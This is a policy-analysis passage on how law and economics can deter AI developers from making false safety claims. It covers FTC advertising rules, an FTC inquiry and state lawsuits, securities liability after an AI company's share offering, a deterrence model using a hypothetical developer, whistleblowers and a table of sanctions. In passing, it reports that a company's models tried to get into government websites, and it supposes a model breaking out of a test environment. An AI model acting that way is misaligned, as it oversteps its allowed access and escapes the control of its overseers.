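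Suppose Larkmoor advertises on 1 June that novices get no more help from L4 than from a search engine, but doesn't run the trial until July. Even if the trial confirms the claim, the company broke the rule in June.

The rule can also require a lot of testing. Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from a model's repeated failures.

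However, the rule covers only claims companies make to sell things. Larkmoor might argue that a system card is a technical report, not an advertisement, but that would be difficult if its sales team sent the card to customers. The claim must also matter to buyers, though the FTC presumes that safety claims do unless the company proves otherwise.

### The FTC inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it sent both companies demands for information, which Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing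 materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with the evidence they held at the time.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not announced legal action against either company or given a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also includes METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents.

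Eight states have gone further. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging among other things that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The lawsuits mostly concern harm to children and vulnerable adults, not catastrophic risk. The states are seeking civil penalties and orders to stop the alleged deception. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would continue to improve them.

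Penalties under state consumer law can add up to large sums. California's unfair competition law, one basis of the state's own lawsuit against OpenAI, allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court may count every misleading brochure or every customer as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If Larkmoor misled 100,000 customers and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $250 million, far above the $1 million limit in SB 53.

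### Have share offerings exposed safety claims to securities law?

Google, Meta and Microsoft were already listed companies, so securities law applied to what they told investors about AI. Anthropic became a listed company too on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

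Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement that describes its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if this document contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. This rule is stricter for the company than SB 53, which has a good-faith exception.

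The potential damages are also on a different scale. In theory they could approach the full $81.3 billion, but only if the falsehood made the shares almost worthless. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price, and a company can reduce them by proving that something else caused the fall. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, so investors who bought in the offering had no loss to recover that day. If the share price held up, a false safety claim could stay in the document for years without leading to any damages under section 11.

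In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). These warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that Anthropic promised them a safe product.

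A warning can itself be misleading, though. In 2021, a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that investors could sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning that security failures might happen when it allegedly already knew of one. Larkmoor would have the same problem if it told investors that its models "could" break out of a test environment after one had already done so.

Being listed also means that Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief will have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. These cover both the accounts and the safety statements in the company's regular reports to investors. The two officers will therefore be vouching by name for some of the company's safety statements, although no AI law requires it.

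Investors already sue over AI claims fairly often. *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that Cornerstone Research counted 15 new AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. The article describes suits over exaggerated AI products, spending and share promotion, and says courts have often been sceptical. It also cites a report that the SEC has stepped back from cases about exaggerated AI claims, which leaves more of the enforcement to private investors.

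### When does a lie pay?

A simple model, which the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, helps to compare these penalties. Let *G* be what a company gains from a false claim, *L* the total it loses if it is caught and punished, and *p* the probability of that. A company that cares only about money will avoid the false claim if

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose Larkmoor falsely claims to have completed all six biological evaluations. This lets it release L4 before a rival's model and earn an extra $50 million. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to offset that gain, and what changes if the gain is ten times larger.

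| Largest penalty | Total | Probability needed for a $50 million gain | Probability needed for a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | Never deters | Never deters |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | About 14% | Never deters |
| 3% of an assumed $65 billion turnover | $1.95 billion | About 2.6% | About 26% |

The $1 million fine is SB 53's maximum for one violation. Even if the state caught every lie, Larkmoor would keep $49 million. The daily penalties come from the proposed FRONTIER Act. The percentage of turnover comes from the EU's AI Act, which applies it to misleading answers to the European Commission, not to public statements in general.

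The assumed turnover is high but not absurd. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion, and the required probability in the last row would rise from 2.6 to 3.3 percent.

A gain of $50 million, on the other hand, may be too low for the largest developers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is about $184 million a day. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a false claim that brought a major release forward by several weeks could plausibly be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

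The table also lists maximum penalties, which regulators rarely collect. Suppose the government notices 40 percent of such lies, proves half of those cases and wins an average of a fifth of the $365 million. Larkmoor's expected penalty would then be $14.6 million, so it would still profit from lying. Whether each day a false report stays online counts as a separate violation is also an open legal question. If a court counted only one violation, the penalty in the second row would fall to the amount in the first.

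Another advantage of daily penalties is that they give Larkmoor a financial reason to immediately correct a false report it has published, whereas a single fixed fine gives it none.

### Losses other than fines

A fine on the company comes out of its shareholders' money, but individuals decide whether to lie. An executive whose bonus depends on L4's release date might gain $1 million from a false claim and lose nothing if Larkmoor pays the fine. Personal liability changes her calculation because, although the company can pay for her lawyers, she would have to serve a prison sentence for perjury herself. But criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, so a long sentence that prosecutors almost never seek may have little effect.

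Lost contracts could easily cost Larkmoor more than a fine. If the exposure of a false claim reduced its $65 billion turnover by 1 percent, it would lose $650 million in revenue. If we treat all of that as lost profit for simplicity, about an 8 percent chance of that loss would be enough to outweigh a gain of $50 million, even without a fine. A hospital chain that had bought L4 because of the false claim might well leave, but a software company that uses L4 to write code might not care how many biological evaluations Larkmoor had run.

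The damage to a developer's reputation is harder to estimate. Anthropic's share offering set a record even though news had come out in the months before it that the company's models had tried to get into government websites. This suggests that buyers of AI shares can tolerate a good deal of bad safety news. But those were safety incidents, not false statements, and investors might react differently to proof that a company had lied.

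### How audits and whistleblowers raise the odds

If only the attorney general is looking, Larkmoor might have a 5 percent chance of being caught. Suppose that an auditor would find the lie with a probability of 40 percent, and that an employee would report it with a probability of 20 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 54%

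With the $365 million penalty, Larkmoor's expected loss would rise from about $18 million to about $199 million. In practice the improvement would be smaller because the three aren't independent. A company that hides records from its auditor will probably hide them from most of its staff too. With a $1 million fine, the improvement would hardly matter, because the expected loss would still be only about half a million dollars.

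Employees are the most likely to know that a company abandoned an evaluation. SB 53 lets the safety staff it protects sue if their employer retaliates against them. Once an employee shows that reporting a problem contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it.

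Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who owns a lot of her employer's shares. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing. An employee who exposed a serious lie during that time could lose much of her wealth, even if nobody retaliated against her.

A reward could make up for this. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If an AI law did the same, a $365 million penalty would bring the person who reported the violation at least $36.5 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and 30 percent of its maximum fine would be $300,000.

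Record-keeping duties also help. The Workado order requires the company to keep the evidence behind its claims, so an investigator can ask for it without waiting for an employee to come forward. If the company had kept no evidence, that would be enough to show a violation.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A careful company and a careless one can both say "safety is our first priority", so the statement doesn't help a listener tell them apart. A "costly signal" is an action that a careful company can afford and a careless one can't, or at least would find unprofitable.

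Suppose that customers' trust is worth $50 million to a developer and an audit costs $3 million. A careful developer with complete test records would pass, but a careless one would first have to spend another $60 million on proper testing. The careful developer would gain $47 million by hiring the auditor and the careless one would lose $13 million, so only the careful one has a reason to do it. A customer who sees a clean report can then infer that the developer was probably careful.

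The signal works because the two companies face different costs. If both spent $3 million on advertisements about safety, customers would learn nothing. They would also learn nothing if the auditor was lenient enough to pass the careless developer without the extra testing. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a similarly weak signal of how dangerous a model is, because a company with good procedures and a dangerous model can obtain one.

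An oath can also be a credible signal, because an officer who lies under oath risks prison, while one who knows her statement is true risks little by signing it. This difference in risk disappears if the statement is so vague that nobody could prove it false.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise required little sacrifice when he made it. He may well mean it, but a less careful chief executive could have said the same thing. If Anthropic later delayed a profitable model for months while its share price fell, the delay would be far better evidence than the promise.

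A safety statement can be informative even if the developer would face no penalty for making it falsely. A developer's admission that its tests can't rule out a serious danger is more believable than a reassurance, because the admission could put customers off. This reasoning has limits, since a developer can also advertise a model's power by calling it dangerous.

### Do heavy penalties make companies vaguer?

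A developer can reduce its expected penalty by telling the truth or by making its claims harder to disprove. Suppose Larkmoor faces a fine of $1.95 billion. If it falsely says that it completed six evaluations, the chance of punishment might be 10 percent, and the expected loss of $195 million would outweigh the $50 million gain. If it instead makes the misleading claim that it "tested L4 extensively", the chance might fall to 1 percent and the expected loss to $19.5 million, which is less than the gain. A high enough fine would deter the vaguer claim too, but it would also make honest companies more nervous about giving details.

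Anthropic's registration statement shows how heavy liability affects what a company writes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks take up 93 of 335 pages. It quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains of repetitive boilerplate and argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, the filing is much more guarded than Amodei's public message a few weeks later, though the two are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would delay a particular model it considered unsafe.

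Still, the 93 pages are of some use. The company admits in a legal document that its safeguards may fail, an admission few advertisements would include. A reader learns less about how likely failure is, because a long list of things that could go wrong doesn't show which ones worry the company's own scientists.

Regulators can limit vagueness by specifying what companies have to disclose. "We tested L4 extensively" would not satisfy a rule that required a list of every evaluation the company began. The Texas settlement similarly requires Pieces to explain its figures, which makes them easier to challenge. Such requirements work best alongside an exception for honest mistakes and lower penalties for companies that correct themselves quickly.

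### Sanctions and checks for each form

The same false claim can cost a developer nothing or billions of dollars, depending on where it appears. The table compares the main forms under American and European law.

| Form | Who checks it? | What can a false statement cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Usually nobody | Embarrassment; a lawsuit if the company never meant to keep it, or if a contract or law makes it binding |
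| Advertisement | The FTC or a state, usually after a complaint | An FTC order, with fines for breaking it; state penalties for each violation |
| System card or other public statement on catastrophic risk | Outside testers if the developer invites them; the state if it investigates | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
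| Answer to the European Commission | The Commission, which can ask for more documents | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Sworn attestation | The officer's own inquiries, then a prosecutor | Up to five years in prison under federal law, if she knew it was false |
| Signed attestation by a federal contractor | The agency; an outside assessor for some defence contracts | Three times the government's losses plus penalties; up to five years in prison for a knowing lie |
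| Statement in a share offering or annual report | Company lawyers and banks; accountants mainly check the financial statements | Damages to investors; up to 20 years in prison for officers who wilfully certify a false report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited certifier, at least once a year | Loss of the certificate for the developer, and of accreditation for a negligent certifier |
| Audit report under Illinois law, from 2028 | An independent auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | No AI auditing licence to lose; possible liability for fraud or negligence |
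| Machine attestation | Anyone with the signed record and the right software | No penalty of its own, but a swapped model or an altered score fails the check |
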